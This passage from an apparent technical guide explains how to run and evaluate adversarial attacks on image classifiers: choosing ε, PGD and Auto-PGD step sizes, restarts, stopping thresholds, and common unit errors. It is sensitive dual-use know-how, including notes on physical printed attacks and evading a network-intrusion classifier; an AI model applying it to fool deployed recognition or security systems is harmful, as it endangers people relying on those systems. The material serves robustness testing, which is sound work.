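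For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 0.5. ImageNet experiments use larger limits, often 2 or 3. L2 and L∞ limits can't be compared directly, because each allows changes that the other forbids. With an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times what an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each by only 0.009, or 2.3/255. The L∞ limit allows every value to change by 8/255, which gives an L2 norm of 1.74.

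An L2 limit chosen for small images does not carry over to larger ones. A limit of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each value by about a third of a grey level.

### What happens as ε grows

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, varying ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale.

- FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and slowly fell to almost 0 at 128.
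- IFGSM produced better adversarial images than FGSM below ε = 48 but did not improve as ε grew further.
- The iterated least-likely-class attack made the classifier mislabel most images even at fairly small ε.

FGSM's success at high ε is not very informative, because it destroys the picture so that people can't recognise it either. The iterated attacks make finer changes, which leave the content visible even at larger ε. Kurakin and colleagues kept to ε of 16 or below in their later experiments because people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all, and the attacks already cause many errors in that range.

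For a network trained to resist attacks, the important reference point is the ε used in training. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at a range of sizes. Below the training value (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10), accuracy was at least as high as at that value. On MNIST it dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, as expected, since the training penalised errors only inside the ε-ball. A network that does well at its training ε may therefore have almost no protection slightly beyond it, and only testing at larger values can show whether it does.

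Although the same MNIST network was trained only against L∞ attacks, it remained quite accurate under L2 attacks of size 4.5. Mądry and colleagues note that changes this large could confuse even a person.

### The grey-image limit

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of mid-grey (0.5). An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.5 can therefore turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey picture one label, which is correct for at most one class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

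Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM, whose full-size step overshoots the grey image. The argument also applies to Kurakin and colleagues' sweep. Their largest ε, 128 out of 255, is just above one half, so the attack could have turned every picture uniformly grey. If IFGSM had stopped improving long before that, its results at 128 reflect a weakness of the attack and not the robustness of Inception v3. Testers can check an attack by raising ε to a level where accuracy should collapse and seeing whether it does.

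An ε well below 0.5 can be too large for some pictures. If all of a picture's pixel values lie between 0.3 and 0.7, an ε of 0.2 is enough to turn it a uniform grey. More generally, if two pictures with different labels are an L∞ distance $d$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $d/2$ of both, so no classifier can be robust on both pictures once ε reaches $d/2$.

### Robust accuracies in 2026

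RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack leaves them with at a fixed ε. The leading entries in spring 2026 were:

| Data set and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy, no attack | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | WideResNet-70-16 |

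The two numbers in each architecture's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic network. CIFAR-100 contains small colour pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and RobustBench uses the same ε for both. The two limits allow different changes, so the higher figure for L2 doesn't mean L2 attacks are easier to resist.

On the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network scores 0% and Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%. The best result is now almost 30 percentage points higher than that at the same ε. Part of the gain comes from the 300 million synthetic images that the leading model's developers added to the training data.

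Even a standard attack at a standard ε can overstate robustness. The second-placed model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowers its score to 73.10%. Seven entries carry a note that they use ε = 0.031 (about 7.9/255), which is slightly smaller than 8/255.

For ImageNet at 4/255, the leaderboard's best entries stood just under 60% in 2024. Reznik and colleagues' 62.3% for Swin-L is close to that, and its sampling error is about three points either way, with only 1,000 test images. Higher figures may exist elsewhere, since Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of model from the benchmark. For example, they exclude classifiers that use randomness when labeling an image, because this often makes gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

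### Two unit errors

Mądry and colleagues state their perturbation limit, ε, as 0.3 for MNIST, on the 0-to-1 scale, and as 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0-to-255 scale. Someone who copies both numbers into a program that uses a single pixel scale will get one of them wrong, which is the error described earlier.

An ε that is far too large will make even a very robust model appear worthless, while one that is far too small may make a weak model appear robust. If ε is 0.3 on images with pixel values from 0 to 255, saving the images as ordinary files rounds the change away completely. Some networks take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 16/255.

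The other error is to apply ε after normalization, the step that subtracts a colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. For the red channel of ImageNet pictures the usual values are 0.485 and 0.229, so a pixel value $x$ becomes

$$z = \frac{x - 0.485}{0.229}$$

In the red channel, a change of δ in $x$ becomes a change of δ/0.229 in $z$, which is 4.37 times as large. If the attack program receives the normalized picture and limits the change in $z$ to 4/255, or 0.0157, the actual pixel value changes by at most 0.0157 × 0.229 = 0.0036, which is 0.92/255. The experimenter then reports an attack at 4/255 but has run one at less than a quarter of that size, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The correct limit for $z$ in this channel is 0.0157/0.229 = 0.0685. The other two channels need slightly different limits because their standard deviations differ.

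Clipping to the valid range can also go wrong after normalization, with the opposite effect: the attack looks much stronger than it is. Valid red values now run from −2.12 to 2.25. If the program clips them to between 0 and 1, a black pixel rises from −2.12 to 0, which is 0.485 on the original scale, or about 31 times the intended limit of 4/255.

The simplest way to avoid both problems is to make normalization the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on raw pixel values. After the run, the experimenter should also compare the adversarial images with the originals. In Croce and colleagues' example, AutoAttack prints the largest change it made, which is 0.03137 (the expected 8/255), and the lowest and highest pixel values, which are 0 and 1.

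### The dispute over small L∞ changes

Researchers disagree about whether a small L∞ limit is a good model of an invisible change, and about whether real attackers need their changes to be invisible.

Mądry and colleagues chose the ε-ball to approximate how similar two images look to a person. If no pixel value moves by more than a few grey levels, the objects keep their positions, shapes and colours, so a person would nearly always give the same label. But the ball leaves out many changes that people hardly notice. Brightening a whole picture by 10/255 exceeds a limit of 8/255, and shifting it sideways by one pixel can give an L∞ distance close to 1 if it contains a sharp edge between black and white. The L∞ limit is therefore more reliable for showing that a change is small than for showing that a change is visible. Mądry and colleagues call for more comprehensive measures of similarity.

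The objection about real attackers is that many can't set individual pixel values, and many don't have to hide. In a robot or a surveillance system, for example, the classifier's input comes from a camera. To test whether small changes survive being photographed, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. A large fraction still fooled the classifier, even though the attack made no allowance for the camera. So small L∞ changes can also be a physical threat, at least when the attacker has the model's weights and the images are flat prints photographed from roughly straight ahead.

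Kurakin and colleagues also describe a different kind of attack by Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. The frames cover few pixels but change them a great deal. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure how well a classifier resists this kind of attack.

Defenders of norm limits generally accept these points. Carlini and colleagues defend the limits as a precise test that a secure model should at least pass. Croce and colleagues add that robustness to changes within these limits has proved useful for other purposes, including transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for another. These are good reasons to run the test and to take a failure seriously, but weaker reasons to trust a model that passes.

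A classifier that passes an L∞ test can still do badly on other image changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist L∞ attacks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they report that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions, which also include noise and blur. RobustBench now ranks models on such corruptions separately from its L∞ and L2 lists.

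## Choosing step size, iterations and restarts

An attack can miss adversarial images inside the ε-ball if its steps are too short, too long or too few, or if it begins from a poor starting point.

### How far a run can travel

In N steps of size α, a pixel value can move by at most Nα. IFGSM starts at the original image, so it can bring a pixel value to the edge of the ε-ball only if

$$N\alpha \ge \epsilon$$

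PGD usually starts at a random point. A pixel value that starts at the lower edge must move 2ε to reach the upper edge, so crossing the ball requires Nα ≥ 2ε. Both conditions assume that every step moves the pixel value the same way. A step in the wrong direction uses up two steps, because another step has to undo it.

Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by one grey level per step (α = 1 on the 0-to-255 scale) and set the number of steps by the rule

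$$N = \min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon)$$

This gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16. They chose the rule heuristically, to reach the edge of the ball while keeping computation manageable. Up to ε = 16, the steps can move a pixel value by a total of 1.25ε. Above that, the rule always gives just four steps more than the minimum needed to reach the edge. At ε = 128 there are 132 steps, and a pixel value reaches the edge only if at most two of them go the wrong way. This may partly explain why their untargeted IFGSM attack stopped improving at large ε.

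The rule is designed for runs that start at the original image. From a random start, 37.5% of pixel values cannot reach the edge they are moving toward within a distance of 1.25ε, even if every step is in the right direction.

Mądry and colleagues used random starts with these settings:

| Data set and use | ε | Steps | Step size | Distance Nα | Distance across the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
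| MNIST, training and testing | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 16 |

All three settings can get from the original image to the edge of the ball, but only the last can cross the whole ball. The shortfall matters less on MNIST because a black pixel can't go below 0, so its allowed range is only 0 to 0.3, which a total movement of 0.4 covers. In CIFAR-10 training, a pixel value that starts at one edge of its range can end up two grey levels short of the other edge.

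Many experimenters now use the rule α = 2.5ε/N, which comes from a later revision of the same paper, where it was used for 100-step attacks at many values of ε. The rule was meant to let a run reach the edge of the ε-ball from any starting point and still have some movement left, since the steps total 2.5ε and crossing the ball takes at most 2ε. The settings in the table don't follow this rule, which would give a step size of about 0.019 for 40 steps on MNIST, and about 2.9 for 7 steps and 1 for 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

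An attack can fail even when its steps can cover enough distance. In that revision, 100-step L2 PGD attacks using the rule failed to find adversarial images for the MNIST network even at quite large ε, such as 4.5. A gradient-free attack then showed that PGD had greatly overestimated the L2 robustness mentioned earlier.

Being able to reach the edge of the ε-ball also matters little for an unprotected classifier, which usually fails before the image gets there. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4. The median number of steps needed to change the label was three, enough to move the image at most three quarters of the way to the edge. Short runs fail mainly on robust classifiers, where accurate measurement matters most.

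### An attack that could not use its budget

A July 2026 experiment on tabular data, not images, shows what happens when the steps are too short. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that separates harmful from harmless network traffic in the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacked at ten values of ε from 0 to 0.30. Their score is the accuracy averaged over that range, so a lower score means a stronger attack. PGD always took ten steps.

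| Attack | Longest possible move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

With a step size of 0.01, ten steps of PGD were weaker than the single step of FGSM. Ten steps of that size can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the allowed perturbation at ε = 0.30. Reaching 0.30 in ten steps requires a step size of at least 0.03. As expected, PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size between 0.02 and 0.05.

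Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not 0.30 as they write. At ε = 0.033, four steps are enough to reach the edge and projection then holds the feature there, so the trouble does not come from projection cutting the steps short at small ε, as they claim. The same arithmetic applies to pixels, although they call the effect specific to rescaled tabular data.

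The recommended step size, ε/N, is an improvement because it scales with ε. But a feature that moves in the wrong direction on one of the N steps can't reach the edge of its allowed range. All the scores come from single runs, so the small difference between the last two rows may be noise.

### Steps that are too long

The two-pixel example shows the opposite error. The attack starts at the original image with ε = 0.1, and the best possible changes are 0.10 for the first pixel ($a$) and 0.05 for the second ($b$). The table shows where the attack ends after ten steps at each step size.

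| Step size | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Final target confidence | Highest confidence during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.838 | 0.877 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.001 | 0.731 |

With a step size of 0.005, the run is too short, and twenty steps would bring the confidence to 0.881. At 0.02, $b$ keeps swinging between 0.04 and 0.06, so a thousand more steps would not raise the confidence.

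A step size of 0.01 reaches the maximum of 0.881, partly by luck, because five steps take $b$ exactly to 0.05, where its slope is zero. If $b$ had started at 0.005, it would have eventually swung between 0.045 and 0.055, with a confidence of 0.880. In general, a smaller step makes the swings smaller but needs more steps to cover the same distance.

Larger steps weaken the attack more. At 0.04, the result depends on whether the run ends on an odd or an even step. At 0.10, which equals ε, ten steps do no better than FGSM. At 0.20, $b$ jumps from one edge of the ball to the other, and the final image has a target confidence far below the original's 0.047. Keeping the best image from the run reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

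Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD with a fixed step size fails to change a real classifier's label, it often gets caught in the same kind of cycle. Each step depends only on the current image, so once an image recurs, the run repeats forever. In the two-pixel run with steps of 0.02, the images after steps 5 and 7 are identical.

They use this to save time by storing a hash of each perturbation and ending the run when a hash repeats. This gives the same robust accuracy as the full run and cuts the number of steps by up to 96%, depending on the model. The cycles they saw lay on the boundary of the ε-ball. Many were two steps long, though cycles of four or more steps were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

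A loss that has stopped rising is weak evidence that the attack has found the image with the highest loss, because the run may be stepping back and forth around one with higher loss.

### Auto-PGD: shortening the step during the run

Long steps cover the ball quickly, while short steps settle close to a maximum. Auto-PGD, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), starts with long steps and halves them when progress stalls. It is designed so that the user sets only the number of steps, and it is one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

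The first step size is 2ε, enough to move any pixel value from one edge of the ball to the other. The program checks its progress at fixed points. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the program halves the step size at all eight, it falls from 2ε to ε/128.

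At each checkpoint, the program halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- The program did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. If the loss rises for three steps, returns to its starting value on the fourth, and then repeats this pattern, exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss. The first condition therefore does not apply, even though the highest loss found is no longer increasing.

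Whenever the program halves the step, it also goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. Short steps can search only a small area, so it makes sense to search around the best image.

The last ingredient is momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. For an L∞ attack that raises the loss, with $g_n$ as the gradient at $x_n$, each iteration computes

$$z = \Pi\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_n)\big)$$

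$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\big(x_n + 0.75\,(z - x_n) + 0.25\,(x_n - x_{n-1})\big)$$

The point $z$ is where ordinary PGD would go next. The image moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which dampens swings. After step 5 of the two-pixel run with α = 0.02, $b$ is at 0.06, up from 0.04. Ordinary PGD would send it back to 0.04. With momentum, it moves by −0.015 + 0.005 and lands on 0.05, the best value. But two steps later it is at 0.062, so momentum alone doesn't stop the swings, and the step size still has to shrink.

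Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. The six used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack ran for the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 classifiers. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six.

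The average gain is less than one percentage point. Switching to either of two other loss functions made a larger difference, lowering the average for the fixed-step version to about 50.4%. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that the experimenter doesn't have to search for a good step size for each classifier.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on four classifiers for 1,000 steps, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. Its loss tended to level off below the value that Auto-PGD reached, regardless of step size. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

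Doldo and colleagues dispute this advantage, reporting that Auto-PGD often performs about as well as fixed-step PGD in their tests, and sometimes worse. They also report that fixed-step PGD on ImageNet typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by RobustBench's set of attacks. The two groups' results are not far apart, since Auto-PGD could gain 0.84 points on average and still tie with fixed-step PGD on many classifiers. Fixed-step PGD with a sensible step size is a good first attack, and checking it with Auto-PGD takes little compute.

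### What more steps and more restarts find

A restart runs the attack again from a new random starting point. The experimenter counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly after every run. Averaging the accuracies of the separate runs would lose the benefit of restarting.

Restarts help most on images where a single run rarely succeeds. If each run has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier on an image, and the runs are independent, 20 runs have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Restarts don't help if no starting point leads to an adversarial image.

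Mądry and colleagues varied both settings on their MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and took 2.5 times as much computation, while increasing the number of runs from 1 to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points and took 20 times as much. Longer runs are therefore the more efficient improvement at first, but restarts found adversarial images that the single longer run had missed. With 20 runs, making each run longer still lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, so the attack had probably not found every adversarial image.

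On CIFAR-10, their larger network kept 50.0% accuracy after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. Both runs used a step size of 2, so the longer one could also travel much further. They report that other settings did not reduce accuracy significantly further.

Auto-PGD does well against both networks for the number of steps it takes. Croce and Hein found that a single 100-step run with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 90.57% on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and 44.75% on their CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST figure is close to what ordinary PGD achieved with 20 runs of 40 steps, which is eight times as many steps. The comparison is rough because the copies Croce and Hein tested had slightly different accuracies on untouched images.

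These gains from restarts seem to conflict with the test using 100,000 random starts, in which all runs on the same image ended at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues also plotted 20 runs step by step, and the loss rose steadily and leveled off after a small number of iterations. These results would suggest that one run is nearly as good as many.

There are two likely reasons why it isn't. First, when an image is close to the boundary between two classes, a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes. Second, the plotted losses come from only five example images. In the MNIST table, using 20 runs instead of one changed the result for 2.8% of the images, and a random sample of five has an 87% chance of including none of those. The test shows that restarts help little on a typical image, but it cannot rule out that they help a lot on a small share of images. On a very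 robust classifier, that share can be a large part of the remaining errors.

In an August 2026 study of PGD runs, Durgule attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, with 20 steps of 0.25ε. These steps can cover a total distance of 5ε, twice what the 2.5ε/N rule allows. The average loss levelled off before step 20 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, which Durgule takes as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That is plausible for a small network, but the two-pixel example shows that loss can also level off because the steps are too long. Durgule could have tested for this with a run of more, shorter steps.

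Durgule also warns against judging robustness by the loss curve, citing two networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Their average losses at the end of attacks at ε = 0.1 were similar (0.388 and 0.440), but their robust accuracies against attacks at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. At ε = 0.1, their robust accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%), so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the loss is a good guide at a given ε.

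The more useful measurement is the step at which each image is first mislabelled. The ordinary network mislabelled most images at the first step, while the first errors of the network trained at ε = 0.1 were spread over many steps. An experimenter can use the same plot to choose N, because a run is too short if images are still being mislabelled for the first time in the last few steps.

### Counting the cost

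The number of forward and backward passes in PGD or Auto-PGD equals the number of images times steps times runs.

| Attack | Images | Steps × runs | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 20 × 1 | 200,000 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 20 × 3 | 600,000 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 16 | 50,000 | 20 × 1 | 1 million |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 10,000 | 100 × 20 | 20 million |
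| A 1,000-step attack on ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,000 × 1 | 50 million |

The rows give the number of passes, not the time, because a pass through an ImageNet network takes far more computation than one through a small MNIST network. The last row follows a long-standing recommendation, cited by Doldo and colleagues, to use at least 1,000 iterations. They compare the computation needed for such a test on ImageNet to 100 epochs of training, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. For the 50,000 validation images, the test is closer to 40 epochs, since the training set has about 1.28 million images.

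Most of this computation goes to images on which the attack never succeeds. Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks often need fewer than ten steps, though some need thousands. Suppose a 1,000-step attack fails on 4,500 of 10,000 images and succeeds on the other 5,500 after ten steps each. If the program drops each image once the attack succeeds, the 4,500 images take 4.5 million passes and the others take only 55,000. Stopping runs once they start to cycle saves some of those 4.5 million passes.

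Runs from different starting points can go in parallel on suitable hardware, but the steps within each run have to be done in order. Twenty runs of 50 steps can therefore finish sooner than one run of 1,000 steps, although both use the same number of passes.

Adversarial training with a 7-step attack takes eight forward and backward passes per update instead of one. Mądry and colleagues used no extra restarts in training because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

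### Raising the settings until accuracy stops falling

No fixed number of steps or restarts is enough for every classifier. The experimenter can instead increase both until the measured accuracy stops changing:

1. Fix ε, the loss and a set of images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack.
2. Run PGD once from a random start with N = 20 and α = 2.5ε/N, which is ε/8. Record whether any image along the way fooled the classifier, not just the last one.
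3. Repeat with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10. Both can still cross the ball in 20 steps.
4. Double N and try the three step sizes again, recalculating 2.5ε/N each time. Continue until doubling N fools the classifier on almost no new images.
5. Keep the best settings and double the number of runs, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on, until this too finds almost nothing new.
6. Double N once more with all the restarts in place. If accuracy falls again, go back to step 5.

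Once an image fails in any round, it stays counted as a failure, so the experimenter can leave it out of later rounds. Each step then takes less compute as images drop out. On 1,000 images, each new failure lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. It is reasonable to stop when two doublings in a row each produce no more than one or two new failures.

With Auto-PGD, the experimenter can skip choosing a step size in steps 2 to 4, but must start the run again after doubling N because the checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations. For a targeted attack, the experimenter watches for the success rate to stop rising.

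The final report should give the step size, the number of steps, the number of runs and the accuracy after each doubling. If the accuracies are 46.1%, 45.8% and 45.8%, more of the same attack would probably achieve little, but if they are 50%, 48% and 46%, the experimenter stopped too early because accuracy was still falling.

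## Stopping when the target class reaches a chosen confidence

A run of fixed length keeps changing an image after the classifier has switched to the target class. In the two-pixel example, steps 4 and 5 only make the classifier more confident. An attacker who doesn't need the extra confidence can test the image after each step and stop once it passes. There are four common ways to decide when a run ends:

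- Fixed N: every image gets the same number of steps, with no test. Kurakin and colleagues and Durgule both did this.
- First misclassification: a targeted run ends when the target class has the highest logit.
- Target confidence: the run ends when the softmax confidence in the target class is at least τ.
- Logit margin: the run ends when the target logit exceeds the highest other logit by at least κ.

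Any run with a test also needs N as a cap, because some images never pass.

The margin κ comes from Carlini and Wagner, who used it in the function their attack minimises and not as a test. For an image $x'$ and target class $t$, part of that function is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This loss falls as the target logit's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ. The loss then stays at −κ, so the attack gains nothing from a larger lead. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) found that a standard implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack sometimes failed to reach κ. They added an explicit test for it and counted a run as a failure if no image passed.

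### The τ rule on a batch

Attack programs process many images at once, and the images reach τ at different steps. The program therefore has to freeze each image when it passes and carry on with the rest:

```
inputs: images x, target classes t, ε, α, N, τ

x_adv  = x                 # for PGD: a random point in each ε-ball
active = all images
conf   = confidence in t at x_adv
stop_step = 0 for images with conf ≥ τ, "none" for the others
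remove images with conf ≥ τ from active

for n = 1 to N:
    if active is empty: end the loop
    for the active images only:
        g     = gradient of -ln(confidence in t) at x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv - α * sign(g)
        x_adv = clip x_adv to [x - ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]
        conf  = confidence in t at x_adv
        where conf ≥ τ:
            stop_step = n
            remove the image from active

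return x_adv, conf, stop_step
```

The test adds little computation, because the forward pass that gives the confidence is also the first half of the next gradient computation. A full run of N steps needs only one extra forward pass.

The confidence test has to come after the projection. At step 6 of the two-pixel run, the target confidence is 0.940 before clipping and 0.877 after. A program that tested before clipping would report success at τ = 0.9, even though no image in the ε-ball reaches that confidence.

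Testing only the last image isn't enough either. In the earlier PGD run, the confidence fell from 0.880 at step 4 to 0.871 at step 5. With τ = 0.875, the program above stops at step 4, while a five-step run tested only at the end counts as a failure.

Saving an image as an ordinary file also rounds its pixel values to whole grey levels, so an image that only just passed may fall below τ. Kurakin and colleagues' attack avoids this because it starts from the original image and takes steps of exactly one grey level. In other attacks, the program should test the rounded image. Carlini and Wagner's changes were often smaller than a grey level. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their attacks.

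An image may reach the cap with the target label but a confidence below τ. The experimenter should report these images separately from those that never took the target label. Otherwise, raising τ lowers the success rate and makes the classifier seem more robust.

### Converting between confidence, loss and margin

Stopping when the target class reaches confidence τ is the same as stopping when the cross-entropy loss for that class falls to $-\ln\tau$. This loss is 0.105 for τ = 0.9 and 0.010 for τ = 0.99.

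Converting a margin takes one more step, because softmax depends on all the logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_t}$ gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{-(z_t - z_j)}}$$

If the target leads every other class by at least κ, no term in the sum exceeds $e^{-\kappa}$. With K classes there are K − 1 terms, so

$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

For a given margin, confidence is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place. A margin of 5 then guarantees a confidence of 0.94 with 10 classes, but only 0.13 with 1,000. If one of the other classes is far ahead of the rest, the same margin gives about 0.993 however many classes there are. The next table gives the margin that guarantees each confidence.

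| Target confidence τ | Target loss | Margin needed, 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.10 | 3.30 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 9.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.60 | 6.79 | 11.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.10 | 13.81 |

A confidence $\tau$ above 0.5 guarantees a margin of at least $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, the value in the two-class column. For example, an image with a confidence of 0.99 has a margin of at least 4.60 on any classifier.

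Stopping at the first misclassification is the same as stopping once the margin is above zero. With more than two classes, the image can be misclassified at a confidence well below 0.5. If an attack on the cat picture brings the logits to 1.5 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 1.6 for ship, the classifier labels it "ship" with a confidence of 0.367. With 1,000 classes, the winning confidence could in principle be barely above 0.001.

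For the two-pixel image, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, IFGSM stops as follows:

| τ | Stopping step | Largest pixel change | Confidence at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.589 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.761 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.877 |
| 0.9 | never | 0.10 | 0.877 at the cap |

### Why the last steps gain so little

The derivative of the loss with respect to the target logit equals the target confidence minus 1, so it shrinks in magnitude from −0.5 to −0.01 as the confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The gradient with respect to the pixels shrinks with it. In the two-pixel example, the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is −38.1 at the original image and −4.9 after step 5.

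The sign of the gradient doesn't shrink, so IFGSM and PGD keep changing the image as fast as before while the confidence hardly rises. Moving the first pixel by 0.02 raises the logit difference $m$ by 0.8. This raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.690, but only from 0.99 to 0.995.

Real networks behave similarly. Carlini and Wagner measured the target logit along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and found that it rose almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9). The confidence therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest around the change of label. With two classes, the margin between the logits must grow by 2.4 to raise the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99, and by another 2.3 to reach 0.999. If the margin grows steadily, each additional nine in the confidence takes about the same number of steps.

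At very high confidence, a margin is the only practical threshold. In single-precision arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to 1 once the margin passes about 17. The computed derivative for the target logit can then be exactly zero, which makes the sign of the pixel gradient unreliable. Li and colleagues used margins of up to 100, which no confidence threshold τ could express in that arithmetic, and they cite the vanishing gradient as a reason to work with logits. In a two-class sign attack, the vanishing gradient matters only near the rounding limit, because until then the cross-entropy loss and the margin give the same gradient signs.

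### What an early stop saves

The usual reason for stopping early is to save computation, and the saving depends mostly on how many runs succeed. With a cap of 100 steps, stopping early saves 90% of the steps if every image reaches τ after 10 steps, but only 27% if 70% of the images never reach τ and the rest reach it after 10.

Doldo and colleagues point out that nobody can tell beforehand which images will resist the attack. Their test for repeated images can safely be combined with a test that stops the run when the target class reaches confidence τ, because once a run starts repeating images, it can't reach a confidence it hasn't already reached.

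A second reason to stop early is to keep the change less visible. *PGD-Imp* (2024), an attack designed to be hard to see, ends a run at the first misclassification so that the image only just crosses the boundary between classes. It tests for misclassification only in the later iterations, when the accumulated change is large enough to survive rounding to whole grey levels. It removes misclassified images from the batch, as in the pseudocode.

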